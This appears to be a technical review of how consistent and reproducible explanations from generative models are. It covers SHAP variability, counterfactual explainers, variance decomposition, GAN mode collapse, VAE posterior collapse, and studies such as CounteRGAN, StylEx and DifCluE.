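# Consistency and reproducibility of explanations made with generative models

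## Generated explanations and the sources of their variation

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system gave a certain output, or of what some internal part of it responds to. Applicants use explanations to contest decisions, auditors to look for hidden biases, and developers to find faults. Many explanations now come from generative models, which produce new images, text or data, whereas an ordinary classifier produces only a label. Training a generative model involves randomness, and running it usually does too. The same decision can therefore get different explanations between runs, and someone who sees only one cannot tell how much of it comes from the decision and how much from randomness.

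Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give an example from German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. A classifier denies a loan to an applicant called Alice. The explanation software lists her credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the three factors that mattered most. A second run of the same software, on the same trained classifier and the same application, lists her savings, her checking account and her credit history. The two lists share no factors, although the decision is the same and the classifier is highly confident in it. If Alice wanted to be accepted next year, she would try to change different things depending on which list she received.

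SHAP, the software in this example, gives each feature of the input a share of the credit for the prediction. To do so, it replaces some of Alice's details with those of other applicants and measures how the classifier's output changes. It picks those applicants at random, which is enough to change the list. SHAP is not a generative model, but a generative explainer has this problem too. It also has to be trained, and another training run would have produced a different explainer.

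### The explained model, the explainer and the generator

The explained model is the model whose decision or behaviour someone wants to understand, here the credit classifier. The explainer is the procedure that produces the explanation, and it may contain its own generative model.

A large part of the work on generated explanations deals with counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that the explained model would classify differently. In the example that Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, use, a model turns down an applicant who earns £50,000 and wants to borrow £10,000 over 35 months, and the counterfactual shows that the same application with an income of £55,000 would succeed. With f for the explained model and x for the input, the explainer looks for

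x′ = arg min cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

which is the cheapest change that flips the decision. "Cheapest" depends on how one measures cost, and several quite different changes can come out about equally cheap. This matters to the person who gets the explanation. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a rejected applicant who hears that she needs €10,000 more income and two more years of work. A second counterfactual, just as valid, shows that she would have got the loan if she had identified as male. Both are true of the model, but only the one about gender would make her call a lawyer.

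For a table of incomes and ages this search is fairly simple. For images it goes wrong, because a classifier will often change its decision after a change to the pixels that no human can see, and a counterfactual that looks identical to the original explains nothing. Generative models help here because they have learned what realistic images look like. The explainer can search in the generative model's latent space, the internal coordinates from which the model produces its output, and leave the individual pixels alone. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, give the usual form of the search, which in simplified notation is

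z′ = arg min over z of [ loss(f(D(z)), y) + λ · cost(x, D(z)) ]

Here z is a point in latent space, D is the part of the generative model that turns the point into an image, y is the target class, and λ sets the weight on staying close to the original. The explained model appears only in the loss term, where it evaluates images produced by D. If D never learned to produce a certain kind of change, no search will find it, however much the classifier relies on it.

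A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an input into a probability distribution over latent coordinates, and a decoder, which turns coordinates back into an input. To make a counterfactual, the explainer draws a point from the encoder's distribution, moves it and decodes the result. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two networks trained against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. In a typical counterfactual set-up, the generator receives the original image, the target class and a vector of random noise.

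A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. The explainer adds noise to the original image and the model then removes it, while the classifier guides each step towards the target class. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. Randomness enters a VAE at the encoder, a GAN through the noise vector, a diffusion model at many steps and a language model at every token.

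A generative model can be involved in an explanation in two ways, which the literature often does not distinguish. In most work on images, it produces the explanation of some other model. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using one black box to explain another. Suppose a generator turns a healthy brain scan into one that the classifier labels as a tumour. The change might reveal the classifier's decision boundary, but it might equally reflect what the generator has learned about how tumours look, or be an accident of the search. Instead of using a generator, they propose taking the pixel values that the classifier relied on in similar scans with tumours and copying them into the healthy scan. Although they are promoting a rival method, their objection does not depend on whether that method is better.

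The generative model can also be the model being explained. This is usual with language models, where researchers want to know why a model gave an answer or what its internal activity represents. One popular explainer is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. When a language model gives a reason for its own answer, it is both the explainer and the model being explained, so it is harder to tell what caused a change in the reason.

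### Three kinds of consistency

It helps to write down everything that an explanation depends on:

e = G(x, f, s, u)

G is the explanation method, x the input and f the explained model. The training seed s is the number that fixes the random choices made while the explainer trains, such as its starting weights and the order of the data. The last term, u, covers randomness when the trained explainer runs, including noise vectors, random starting points, token draws and the small rounding differences that appear when a processor adds the same numbers in a different order. Once all of these are fixed, there is only one explanation. Hinns and colleagues use a stricter form of this approach, in which an explainer with fifty seeds counts as fifty different methods.

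Each kind of consistency then comes from changing one thing and leaving the rest alone.

| | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-run consistency | The noise u | Input, explained model, trained explainer |
| Retraining consistency | The training seed of the explainer or of the explained model | Input, training data, method |
| Neighbour stability | The input x, slightly | Both models, and ideally the noise |
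| Disagreement between methods | The method G | Input, explained model |

The row on neighbour stability includes the word "ideally" because, if the noise also varies in a test of similar inputs, differences that a rerun on one input would have produced anyway will be attributed to the inputs. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) illustrates the aim of neighbour stability with a loan example, in which two rejected applicants with nearly identical finances should get similar advice.

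The table includes disagreement between methods mainly so that readers can set it aside. Two methods may define a good explanation differently (fewest changed features, say, or smallest total change), so their explanations can reasonably differ. In experiments by Hinns and colleagues, variants of one counterfactual package, DiCE, differed from each other more than the package's random search differed from itself across seeds. Differing definitions can't explain why a single method gives different explanations when it is rerun.

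The literature on robust counterfactuals mostly does not cover this variation. The survey by Jiang and colleagues sorts the field into four kinds of robustness: to changes in the explained model, to the choice among several equally accurate models, to small departures from the advice when a person carries it out, and to small changes in the input. None of the four concerns the explainer's own randomness. Most of these tests also don't measure whether the explanation stays the same. Robustness to model changes, for example, requires that an old counterfactual still gets the same answer from the updated model, so that an applicant who did reach £55,000 still gets the loan. An explainer could pass this test and still give completely different advice on every run, as long as each piece of advice kept working.

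Images add a difficulty, because variation between them can count as a good thing. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, a 2025 paper on explainers for image classifiers, finds only one earlier method in its field whose evaluation compares several counterfactuals of the same image, a diffusion-based explainer called DiME. That evaluation measures how different the images look and reports the result as diversity. Kirilenko and colleagues also list diversity as something generative counterfactuals still lack. Diversity and consistency are compatible if the user sees the alternatives side by side. A user who gets a single image, and doesn't know that the next run would have produced a different one, gains nothing from the diversity.

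### Splitting the variation in two

For one input and one explained model, chance acts twice. It acts when the explainer trains, and again each time the trained explainer runs. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits the overall variation accordingly:

Var(e) = 𝔼ₛ[ Var(e | s) ] + Varₛ( 𝔼[e | s] )

The term 𝔼ₛ[Var(e | s)] is the variation within a trained explainer, which is how much one explainer's explanations vary from run to run, averaged over many explainers. The term Varₛ(𝔼[e | s]) is the variation between trained explainers, which is how much their average explanations differ. The explanation has to be numerical, for instance a list of changes to features or pixels, and the formula applies to each number in the list. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, derive the same split with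 the explained model's parameters in place of s, because they study uncertainty in the explained model. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) applies the split to AI agents, where one random process produces an agent and another affects its test score, and points out that the split is exact, meaning that the two terms add up to the total variance.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether variation arises within trained explainers or between them. Suppose a classifier stops calling a person blond if the hair gets darker or a beard appears, and an explanation scores 1 if it darkens the hair and 0 if it adds a beard. If every trained explainer picks between the two with equal probability, the variance within explainers is 0.25 and the variance between them is zero. If instead half of all training runs produce an explainer that always darkens the hair and the other half produce one that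 always adds a beard, the variance within explainers is zero and the variance between them is 0.25. The total is the same, but someone who reruns a single trained explainer will see frequent disagreement in the first case and perfect agreement in the second, even though the explanation is just as arbitrary. If half the explainers darken the hair 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time, the variance is 0.09 within explainers and 0.16 between them.

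To estimate both parts, a researcher has to train several explainers and run each one several times. The average squared difference between two runs of the same explainer is twice the within part. The average squared difference between runs of two separately trained explainers is twice the total, and subtracting the within part from the total gives the between part. Chen and colleagues ran LIME, a stochastic explainer, only once for each sampled model, and they note that this gives the total but not the two parts.

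Even a deterministic explainer can give different explanations after it is rebuilt. The method of Kelly and colleagues gives the same counterfactual each time it runs, but it relies on a stored collection of pixel explanations, built by a tool that starts from random partitions of each image. Rebuilding the collection from different partitions might well change the counterfactuals.

Three works have compared the effect of the explained model's training seed with that of the explainer's own randomness, and they disagree on which matters more. Hinns and colleagues used a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) on a census dataset, with fifty seeds for the model and fifty for DiCE's random search. The average number of features that the counterfactuals changed, over the same 500 people, varied more with the explainer's seed than with the model's. *A Human-Centric Approach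 to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports the opposite. For each of several online courses, it trained five neural networks with different seeds, then ran the counterfactual explainer on one network five times, with different seeds, for the same 100 students. The importance of each feature varied a lot across networks and much less across runs of the explainer, and in two courses the explainer's seed made almost no difference. For SHAP, Hwang and colleagues report that the relative importance of the two sources tends to depend on the size of the dataset.

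The two counterfactual studies probably conflict less than they appear to. DiCE's random search swaps in values from other people's records, first for one feature and then for more, and stops as soon as the decision flips, so its result depends heavily on chance. The studies also measured different things, and an average over 500 people hides much of what happens to each person. It would be unwise to apply either result to a deep generative explainer, which has a training seed, unlike DiCE's random search.

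The causes discussed in later sections affect the two parts of the variation differently. Unstable training of GANs and VAEs mostly adds variation between explainers. Mode collapse is a generative model's failure to produce some of the distinct kinds of output present in its data. It also adds variation between explainers when different training runs lose different kinds. But it can reduce the variation within an explainer, because a generator left with only one kind of output will produce that kind on every run. A test based only on reruns would then give the collapsed model a better score.

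Entanglement means that one latent coordinate changes several meaningful properties, or that one property is spread over several coordinates. It too contributes mainly to the between part of the variation, because two training runs need not mix the properties in the same way. If the search starts from a random latent point, entanglement also adds to the within part. It can also reduce neighbour stability, which the formula leaves out because it holds the input fixed.

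A trained sparse autoencoder gives the same features for the same activations, so nearly all the variation is between training runs. Diffusion noise instead causes variation within a single trained explainer. Explanations written by language models vary within an explainer because of token sampling and rounding, and between explainers when a new version of the model replaces the old one. If the model is explaining itself, the new version also changes f, so the variation between explainers reflects changes in both the explanation and the model being explained.

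The same arithmetic extends to more than two sources. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) divides the variance of automated scores for descriptions of what goes on inside language models among five sources, which it calls corpus, draw, explainer, paraphrase and architecture. The explainer accounts for only 5 to 11 percent of the variance across four kinds of score and two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The largest source depends on the score. For simulation scores, it is the draw, at about half of the variance in both models. For fuzzing scores, it is the corpus in Pythia (48 percent) and the paraphrase in Apertus (57 percent, with a wide interval of 38 to 80). Two quite different explanations can get the same score, so the explainer's small share does not mean that its explanations barely changed.

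### What the surveys establish

Two surveys are the obvious sources for a general verdict on whether generated explanations are stable, but neither has measured this. Kirilenko and colleagues list "Are counterfactuals stable?" as an open problem, by which they mean neighbour stability. They note that work on tabular data has found cases where a slight change to the input drastically alters the counterfactual, and they ask whether generative explainers share this weakness or do better. They also mention that GANs train unstably and are prone to mode collapse, but they treat this as a limit on diversity. They don't ask whether rerunning or retraining the explainer would give the same counterfactual.

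*Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a systematic review from the University of Jyväskylä, covers 63 articles (18 reviews and 45 primary studies) on explaining generative models. It criticizes researchers for applying methods designed for classifiers, such as SHAP and LIME, to generative models, where the explanations are often "unstable, non-reproducible, or only superficially informative".

This is an argument rather than a finding, and the review gives no source when it first makes it. When it repeats the point about attribution scores, it cites a 2020 paper by Slack and colleagues on adversarial attacks, but that paper is about deliberately fooling LIME and SHAP, which is a different problem from an explainer that changes its answer when nobody is attacking it. The review also cites earlier reviews for the claim that such explanations are inconsistent, but it reports no rerun experiment.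 It could hardly have pooled results from its 45 primary studies, because it lists thirteen as offering techniques with no evaluation, and in many of the others the metrics measure the model's performance rather than the explanation.

The claim may still be right, and Alice's two lists show that SHAP can be unstable even on an ordinary classifier. But there is a gap in the review's argument that explanations of generative models will be unstable because the models give different outputs for the same input. If a language model answers the same question in two different ways, one would want a different explanation for each answer. An explanation is unstable only if it changes while the output stays fixed, as it did for Alice. A fair test on a generative model would save one output and explain it many times.

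## Mode collapse and unstable training in GAN and VAE explainers

A GAN explainer can give the same explanation on every run and a different one after retraining. To see why, it helps to look at how a GAN trains. Write G for the generator and D for the discriminator, as the GAN literature does (in this section, the letters no longer mean the explanation method and the decoder). For any image, D returns the probability that the image is real. Training works on a single objective:

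min over G, max over D of 𝔼ₓ[ log D(x) ] + 𝔼_z[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

Here x is a real image and z is a vector of random noise. The sum is large when the discriminator D gives real images high probabilities and generated images low ones, so training D raises the sum and training the generator lowers it.

Training alternates between the two networks. In each round, the training program draws some real images and some noise vectors, uses the generator to turn the noise into images, and adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly to raise the objective. Then it freezes the discriminator, draws fresh noise, and adjusts the generator's weights to lower the objective. It repeats both steps many thousands of times.

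In theory this ends well. For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / ( p_data(x) + p_G(x) )

where p_data and p_G are the densities of real and generated images. If the discriminator reached this optimum after every change to the generator, the only solution would be p_G = p_data, and the generator would produce every kind of image as often as it occurs in the data. In practice the discriminator gets only a few steps per round, and collapse becomes possible.

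While the discriminator is frozen, the generator's part of the objective is an average over its outputs, with no term that rewards variety. The generator can therefore minimize this average by producing only the kind of image that the discriminator currently scores as most realistic.

The classifier from the previous section stops labeling a person blond if the hair gets darker or a beard appears. Suppose half of the real "not blond" images show dark hair, the other half show beards, and the generator has drifted into producing only beards. The best discriminator now gives a bearded image a probability of being real of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third, and a dark-haired image a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0), or 1. The generator therefore maximizes the discriminator's score by switching entirely to dark hair. The best discriminator's two probabilities then swap, and beards score highest again.

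Real generators move in small steps, and many GANs train without trouble. But when a generator goes back and forth like this, the kind of image it ends up with depends on when training stops and on the starting weights and data order, both of which the seed fixes.

### Ignoring the image and ignoring the noise

The generator in an explainer usually receives the original image, the target class and sometimes noise, but it can learn to ignore the image. The adversarial part of the loss depends on whether the output looks real, and another part depends on whether the explained model assigns it to the target class. One good image of the target class does well on both, whatever the input. Unless another term ties the output to the original, training may produce a generator that returns that same image for every input. *CounteRGAN* (Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues, 2021) calls this failure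 mode collapse, meaning that a generator gives identical or similar outputs regardless of its inputs.

The generator can also learn to ignore the noise. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues, 2021) trains a GAN on faces with a loss that encourages the counterfactual to get the target label, look real, stay close to the original pixel by pixel, and contain enough information for the generator to turn it back into the original. None of these terms rewards the generator for producing different counterfactuals of the same face from different noise vectors. A generator that ignores the noise gives each person the same counterfactual on every run, even if several others would have been just as valid.

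A tester can detect a generator that ignores the image by comparing the counterfactuals of different people. This comparison won't detect a generator that ignores only the noise, because different people still get different counterfactuals.

### Posterior collapse in VAEs

A VAE has no discriminator, but its latent code can become useless in another way. For each input x, training maximises

𝔼_{q(z|x)}[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

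where q(z|x) is the distribution over latent coordinates that the encoder returns for x, p(x|z) is the decoder, and p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the fixed one, and it is zero only if the encoder returns the fixed distribution for that input. If it does so for every input, z contains no information about the image.

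A VAE can bring the KL term in its loss to zero by making the encoder's output match the prior for every image. Usually that would ruin the reconstruction, so training keeps the KL term above zero. But a very flexible decoder, such as one that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, may model the images well without using the latent code z. Training can then minimize the loss by bringing the KL term down to zero, after which the decoder ignores z, a failure called posterior collapse.

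Complete posterior collapse makes a counterfactual search fail, which is fairly easy to notice because changing z affects neither the decoded image nor the classifier's decision. Partial collapse is harder to notice. If the decoder uses only 20 of its 32 latent coordinates, the search still returns a plausible counterfactual, but it can't make changes that need the other 12. If retraining with another seed leaves different properties out of the latent code, the same person may get a different explanation.

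### Why rerunning a collapsed explainer detects nothing

In the previous section's example, with 1 for darker hair and 0 for a beard, the variance of 0.25 lay entirely within explainers if each chose evenly, and entirely between them if each always made the same choice. Real training runs might produce a mixture. If a share c of them collapse, half to hair and half to beards, and the rest cover both evenly, then

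within = (1 − c)/4 and between = c/4

The total stays at 0.25 whatever c is. The same numbers give the chance that two explanations of one image disagree:

| Share of training runs that collapse | Two runs of one explainer disagree | Runs of two separately trained explainers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 25% | 50% |
| All | 0% | 50% |

The explainers in the bottom row return the same answer on every run. A researcher who tested explainers only by rerunning them would therefore wrongly conclude that these are the most reliable, even after a thousand runs.

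Retraining can reveal the problem, but once may not be enough. If every explainer collapses and the two outcomes are equally likely, two explainers agree by chance half the time, and five agree about 6% of the time. If nine in ten training runs collapse to hair, five explainers agree 59% of the time. If every run collapses to hair, perhaps because beards are rare in the training images, both variances are zero and retraining will never reveal the beard. Someone would have to add beards to a few photographs by other means and check how the classifier responds.

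### CounteRGAN: generating a change instead of an image

CounteRGAN is an explainer from 2020 that Nemirovsky and colleagues designed partly to prevent collapse. Its generator outputs a change, or residual, which the program adds to the original input. The counterfactual is therefore x + G(x). With f_t for the probability that the explained model gives to the target class t, the objective is

𝔼[ log D(x) ] + 𝔼[ log(1 − D(x + G(x))) ] + 𝔼[ log(1 − f_t(x + G(x))) ] + α‖G(x)‖₁ + β‖G(x)‖₂²

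The two terms with D are the usual GAN objective. A generator trained on them alone would change nothing, because an unaltered input already looks real. The term with f_t pushes the counterfactual into the target class, and the last two terms penalise large changes.

Nemirovsky and colleagues compared this with an ordinary GAN, which took the same inputs but generated the whole counterfactual. They used MNIST (handwritten digits, which the explainer had to turn into a 4), medical records of patients with and without diabetes, and COMPAS, a dataset of 7,214 arrests in Florida used to predict who will reoffend. The results below are for the versions with access to the gradients of the model being explained. The gain is the rise in the target class's probability. The reconstruction error comes from a separate network trained to reproduce real data, and a low error is supposed to mean that the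 counterfactual is realistic.

| Dataset | Explainer | Gain (higher is better) | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Size of change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary GAN | 0.69 | 4.50 | 151.98 |
| MNIST | CounteRGAN | 0.80 | 3.95 | 79.47 |
| Diabetes | Ordinary GAN | 0.15 | 3.33 | 9.46 |
| Diabetes | CounteRGAN | 0.33 | 1.79 | 6.91 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary GAN | 0.29 | 0.57 | 7.32 |
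| COMPAS | CounteRGAN | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

CounteRGAN has the best result on every measure for the digits and the diabetes records. On COMPAS it makes much smaller changes, but the ordinary GAN has four times the gain and a lower reconstruction error. The description of the ordinary GAN includes no penalty on large changes, so some of CounteRGAN's advantage in the last column may come from having one rather than from its residual design.

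None of these columns measures collapse. The direct evidence is visual. The ordinary GAN turns a 7 and a 9 into practically the same 4, and in a synthetic example it maps five different points to about the same place.

The COMPAS row contains an indirect sign of mode collapse, though. The ordinary GAN's counterfactuals are easier to reconstruct than real records, with an average error of 0.57 against 0.87. Their confidence interval, across more than 1,400 test records, is ±0.00 to two decimals, against ±0.09 for CounteRGAN. A generator that gives nearly everyone the same very typical record would produce both results. If that happened, the collapsed explainer scored better on reconstruction error, the measure of realism.

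For one defendant, a 24-year-old man with three prior offences, the ordinary GAN's counterfactual is 23 years older, female and white, and has four fewer priors, which gives an impossible total of minus one. Nemirovsky and colleagues take the changes of race and sex as a sign that the classifier is probably biased. But if the generator has collapsed and gives everyone roughly the same record, and that record describes a white woman, every black man will appear to need a different race and sex. The classifier may still be biased, and a version of CounteRGAN that works without gradients also changed this man's race. One could check by restoring his original race in the counterfactual and seeing whether the prediction changes.

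Neither generator in this comparison takes noise as input. Apart from rounding differences, a trained CounteRGAN therefore gives the same explanation for the same input every time, and its explanations vary only between training runs. Nemirovsky and colleagues do not report retraining the model, and their confidence intervals describe variation among test inputs.

Their convergence proof doesn't guarantee consistent explanations either. It covers the version without gradients and shows that, under ideal training, the counterfactuals taken together follow the distribution of real data weighted by f_t. This determines how often each kind of counterfactual appears in the population, but not who gets which one. With two rejected applicants and two acceptable profiles, either pairing produces the same distribution, so two perfectly trained explainers could give Alice different advice. The proof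 leaves out the penalty on large changes, which would favour the pairing with smaller changes but might not decide between two that are about equally good.

### The same change for everyone

A residual generator, which outputs a change to be added to the input, makes one kind of collapse harder because different inputs normally give different results. But the generator can still learn a single change δ and apply it to every input, so that G(x) = δ. Since the explanation is the change, every input then gets the same explanation. A test of variety among the counterfactuals does not detect this collapse, because x + δ varies exactly as much as the original inputs do.

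The training objective doesn't prevent the generator from adding the same change δ to every input. If δ is small, looks realistic and flips most decisions, it scores well on every term of the objective. Requiring the generator to turn each counterfactual back into its original doesn't prevent this either, because the generator can simply subtract δ.

Van Looveren and colleagues show something close to this in BIN, an older explainer they used as a baseline. When the task was to make faces smile, BIN added a similar smile effect to each face, whatever it looked like. Its training included a loss for turning counterfactuals back into originals, but this did not prevent the repetition. BIN isn't a residual GAN, but it has connections that carry details of the input straight to the output, so its images still differed as much as the people in them.

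On the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, BIN scored 96.56 against 5.76 for the new method (lower is better). On the inception score, which rewards images that are both recognisable and varied, BIN scored 2.89 against 3.33, only 13% lower. The problem showed up in FID probably because the pasted smiles looked bad. A repeated change that looked good might have scored well on both metrics.

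Similar explanations for different people can also be correct. If the explained model is linear, f(x) = w·x + b with a decision boundary at zero, the smallest change that brings x to the boundary is

δ(x) = −( f(x) / ‖w‖² ) · w

Every δ(x) lies along w, and people who got the same decision differ only in how far they have to move. A tester who finds the same change for everyone therefore has to check whether the explained model really treats people this uniformly, for instance by taking a sample of them and searching directly for smaller changes.

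### StylEx and the attempts to reproduce it

For evidence that collapse can destroy an explanation altogether, the best case is StylEx, which *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator in which single internal coordinates often control recognisable properties such as glasses or hair colour. An encoder turns the original image into a latent vector, and the generator rebuilds the image from that vector together with the explained model's output. Training combines the usual adversarial loss with a reconstruction loss and with the term

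KL( f(x′) ‖ f(x) )

where x′ is the rebuilt image. The term is small when the explained model gives the rebuilt image the same class probabilities as the original, so the generator cannot leave out details that matter to the classifier without raising the loss.

After training, a procedure called AttFind changes each coordinate in turn on a set of images and measures the average effect on the classifier. It keeps the coordinate with the largest effect, removes the images on which that coordinate already had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest to produce a short list of attributes. An experiment on 1,000 images per classifier counted how often changing up to ten of these attributes could flip the decision, with and without the classifier's involvement in training.

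| Classifier | Flipped, generator trained without the classifier | Flipped, full StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The classifier's involvement hardly matters for faces but is essential for retinal scans. *Explaining in Style* reports that without it, all the generated retinal images collapsed to "healthy". The signs of disease are small and local, and a generator can produce convincing retinas without them. This collapse was probably systematic, so retraining with another seed might well have given the same result. It was easy to notice, because an explainer that never flips a decision has clearly failed. But a generator that had lost only one of several disease signs would still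 have flipped decisions, and the figures in the table might have looked fine.

To test retraining consistency, one would train StylEx several times with different seeds and compare the lists of attributes. AttFind could amplify small differences between training runs, because each attribute it selects determines which images remain for the next selection. If glasses and grey hair have nearly the same effect on an age classifier, a slight change could swap their order and alter the rest of the list.

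van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, tried to reproduce the work. The training code was not public, so they rebuilt the model in another software framework and loaded the original trained weights. For the age classifier, they recovered the same top four attributes: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, and dark or white hair. This is good evidence that the explanation holds when the software changes. It doesn't show what another training run would find, which would be hard to test without the training code.

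The replication team also trained their own model on small images of the digits 8 and 9. Each run of 50,000 steps took about nine hours. Training was volatile. The reconstruction loss would stay high for a long time and then drop suddenly, or not drop before the run ended. The team concluded that the original results are probably replicable but that "their replicability may be stochastic". The model that converged had been paired by mistake with a classifier that always output 8, which amounts to training without a classifier. They ran out of time before running AttFind on it, so they have no second list of attributes to compare with the original.

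A second replication, also called *[Re] Explaining in Style*, went further with training. It built StylEx from scratch, trained models on three datasets at reduced resolution and ran a user study with 54 people. Its results support the original claims that the attributes are distinct, sufficient to flip decisions and, to a certain degree, identifiable by humans, although the poorer images prevent direct comparison with the original. This is encouraging, but it concerns whether the method works when someone else trains it, and two StylEx models could both pass that test even if one ranked glasses first and the other ranked wrinkles first.

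Computing time is a large part of the problem. Training the original StylEx took about a week on eight GPUs, according to van de Geijn and colleagues, so ten seeds for one classifier would take about ten weeks on the same machines. The small digit model would be a more practical place to start, since ten seeds would take about four days on a single GPU.

### Stabilising GAN training

There are many methods for making GANs more stable, and the best known replaces the loss. A Wasserstein GAN measures the distance between real and generated data as

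W = max over h of 𝔼_data[ h(x) ] − 𝔼_G[ h(x) ], with the slope of h at most 1

The function h replaces the discriminator and returns a score instead of a probability. W can be understood as the least work needed to move the generated data onto the real data. If half the real images lie at position 0 and half at position 1, and a collapsed generator produces only 0, then half of its output has to move a distance of 1, and W is 0.5. If the generator produced both positions equally often, W would be zero.

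The ordinary GAN loss also penalises a generator that misses half the data, provided the discriminator is optimal. But when real and generated images barely overlap, a very good discriminator gives the generator almost no gradient, whereas the Wasserstein score still provides a useful one. The Wasserstein score weakens the incentive to collapse but does not remove it, because the network that scores the images is never quite optimal in practice, and while that network is held fixed, the generator can still do best by producing only the highest-scoring output.

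Regularisation adds restrictions to training, such as a gradient penalty, which keeps the slope of the scoring function close to 1, or spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input. Another approach shows the discriminator a whole batch of images at once so that it can detect repetition. This should help against a generator that returns the same image of a 4 for every input, but it would do little against one that adds the same smile to every face, since the images in the batch would still differ.

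Training was volatile in the replication by van de Geijn and colleagues, even though they used a Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. The loss may not be at fault, because they did not know many of the original settings and had no time to search for good ones. Explainers trained with a stabilising method still need a retraining test.

Reviews of the field are cautiously positive. *Diversity in Stable GANs*, a systematic review by Cobbinah, Nunoo-Mensah and colleagues that pays particular attention to medical imaging, sorts the remedies into changes of architecture, changes of loss, regularisation, and hybrids of these. It finds the hybrids "particularly promising". Barsha and Eberle (2025), in *An In-Depth Review and Analysis of Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks*, see gaps and shortcomings in the existing remedies. *HingeRLC-GAN* (2025), which combines loss and regularisation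 in a new way, still describes mode collapse as a significant challenge. Progress is also hard to judge. Duym, Oramas Mogrovejo and Anwar (2025), in *Quantifying Generative Stability*, argue that existing metrics for collapse are often insufficient because they rely on simplified datasets, such as synthetic data or stacked MNIST digits.

Fixing mode collapse can make an explainer look worse by lowering its repeat-run consistency. Suppose all the explainers in the hair-and-beard example used to collapse to one option, and a new loss makes each of them cover both evenly. Users who always got the same explanation now get a different one on half of their reruns. They are better off because they can discover the second explanation, but someone who judged the new loss by repeat-run consistency would reject it.

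### DifCluE: showing several modes at once

One remedy is to find the different kinds of counterfactual and show the user all of them. *DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) does this with a diffusion autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code and uses a diffusion model as its decoder. Diffusion training has no discriminator, so it avoids the cycling described above, although strong guidance towards a target class can still reduce variety.

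The autoencoder splits each image into a semantic code z, which holds most of the meaningful content, and a second code for the remaining fine detail. DifCluE sorts the semantic codes of a class into k clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. It then trains a linear classifier to predict the cluster from the code. The classifier's weights for cluster j give a direction w_j, and the counterfactual for that cluster comes from decoding

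z′ = z + α · w_j

with the fine detail left as it was and α setting the size of the change. A user who wants more alternatives can increase k without retraining the autoencoder. DISSECT, the earlier explainer that Jain and colleagues compare it with, needs retraining for that.

The test of whether the method finds real modes merged two attributes of celebrity photographs into one class, such as blond hair and bangs, and checked whether the two counterfactuals separated them again. A separate network judged whether each image had acquired the right attribute. The reported success rate was 83% for DifCluE and 53% for DISSECT. The gap varied by attribute, with 85% against 61% for "young", 87% against 51% for "smiling", and 75% against 59% for "eyeglasses". The two methods were close on other measures. DifCluE's images were somewhat more realistic (an FID of 9.26 against 11.0), while DISSECT's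 two counterfactuals were slightly easier to tell apart (a classifier separated them correctly 95% of the time, against 93% for DifCluE).

In the hair-and-beard example, an explainer like this would always return both 0 and 1, so its output would not vary as long as it found the same two clusters. The paper describes the method as identifying modes consistently, but it reports no test across seeds, and k-means usually starts from randomly chosen centres. The experiment also had two modes by construction, whereas in a real class of skin cancers nobody knows the right k, and a different k would divide the same images differently.

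The clusters also come from the images' codes and class labels, so they describe how the class varies in the data. The explained model may not use all of that variation. If a classifier recognised the merged class by bangs alone, DifCluE could still give blond hair as a second explanation, and it might do so on every run.

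## Entangled latent spaces in counterfactual explainers

DifCluE takes its direction from clusters of codes and moves along it once. Most explainers that work in a latent space have to search for the right move, with the explained model as a guide. An encoder first turns the photograph into a code z₀. (An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so the explainer looks for the code whose decoded image best matches the photograph.) The explainer then changes the code in small steps:

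z ← z − η · ∇_z [ loss(f(D(z)), y) + λ · distance(D(z₀), D(z)) ]

This is the first section's search done in steps of size η, where D is again the decoder. The gradient ∇_z points in the direction that increases the bracketed expression fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. The search stops when f assigns the decoded image to the target class, and that image is the counterfactual.

Suppose a classifier f detects whether a face is smiling and does not use age. In an entangled latent space, the steps that produce the smile may also add wrinkles. The wrinkles don't affect f's output, and the distance term penalises them only a little, so the search leaves them in. The user sees an older, smiling person and may conclude that the classifier associates smiling with age.

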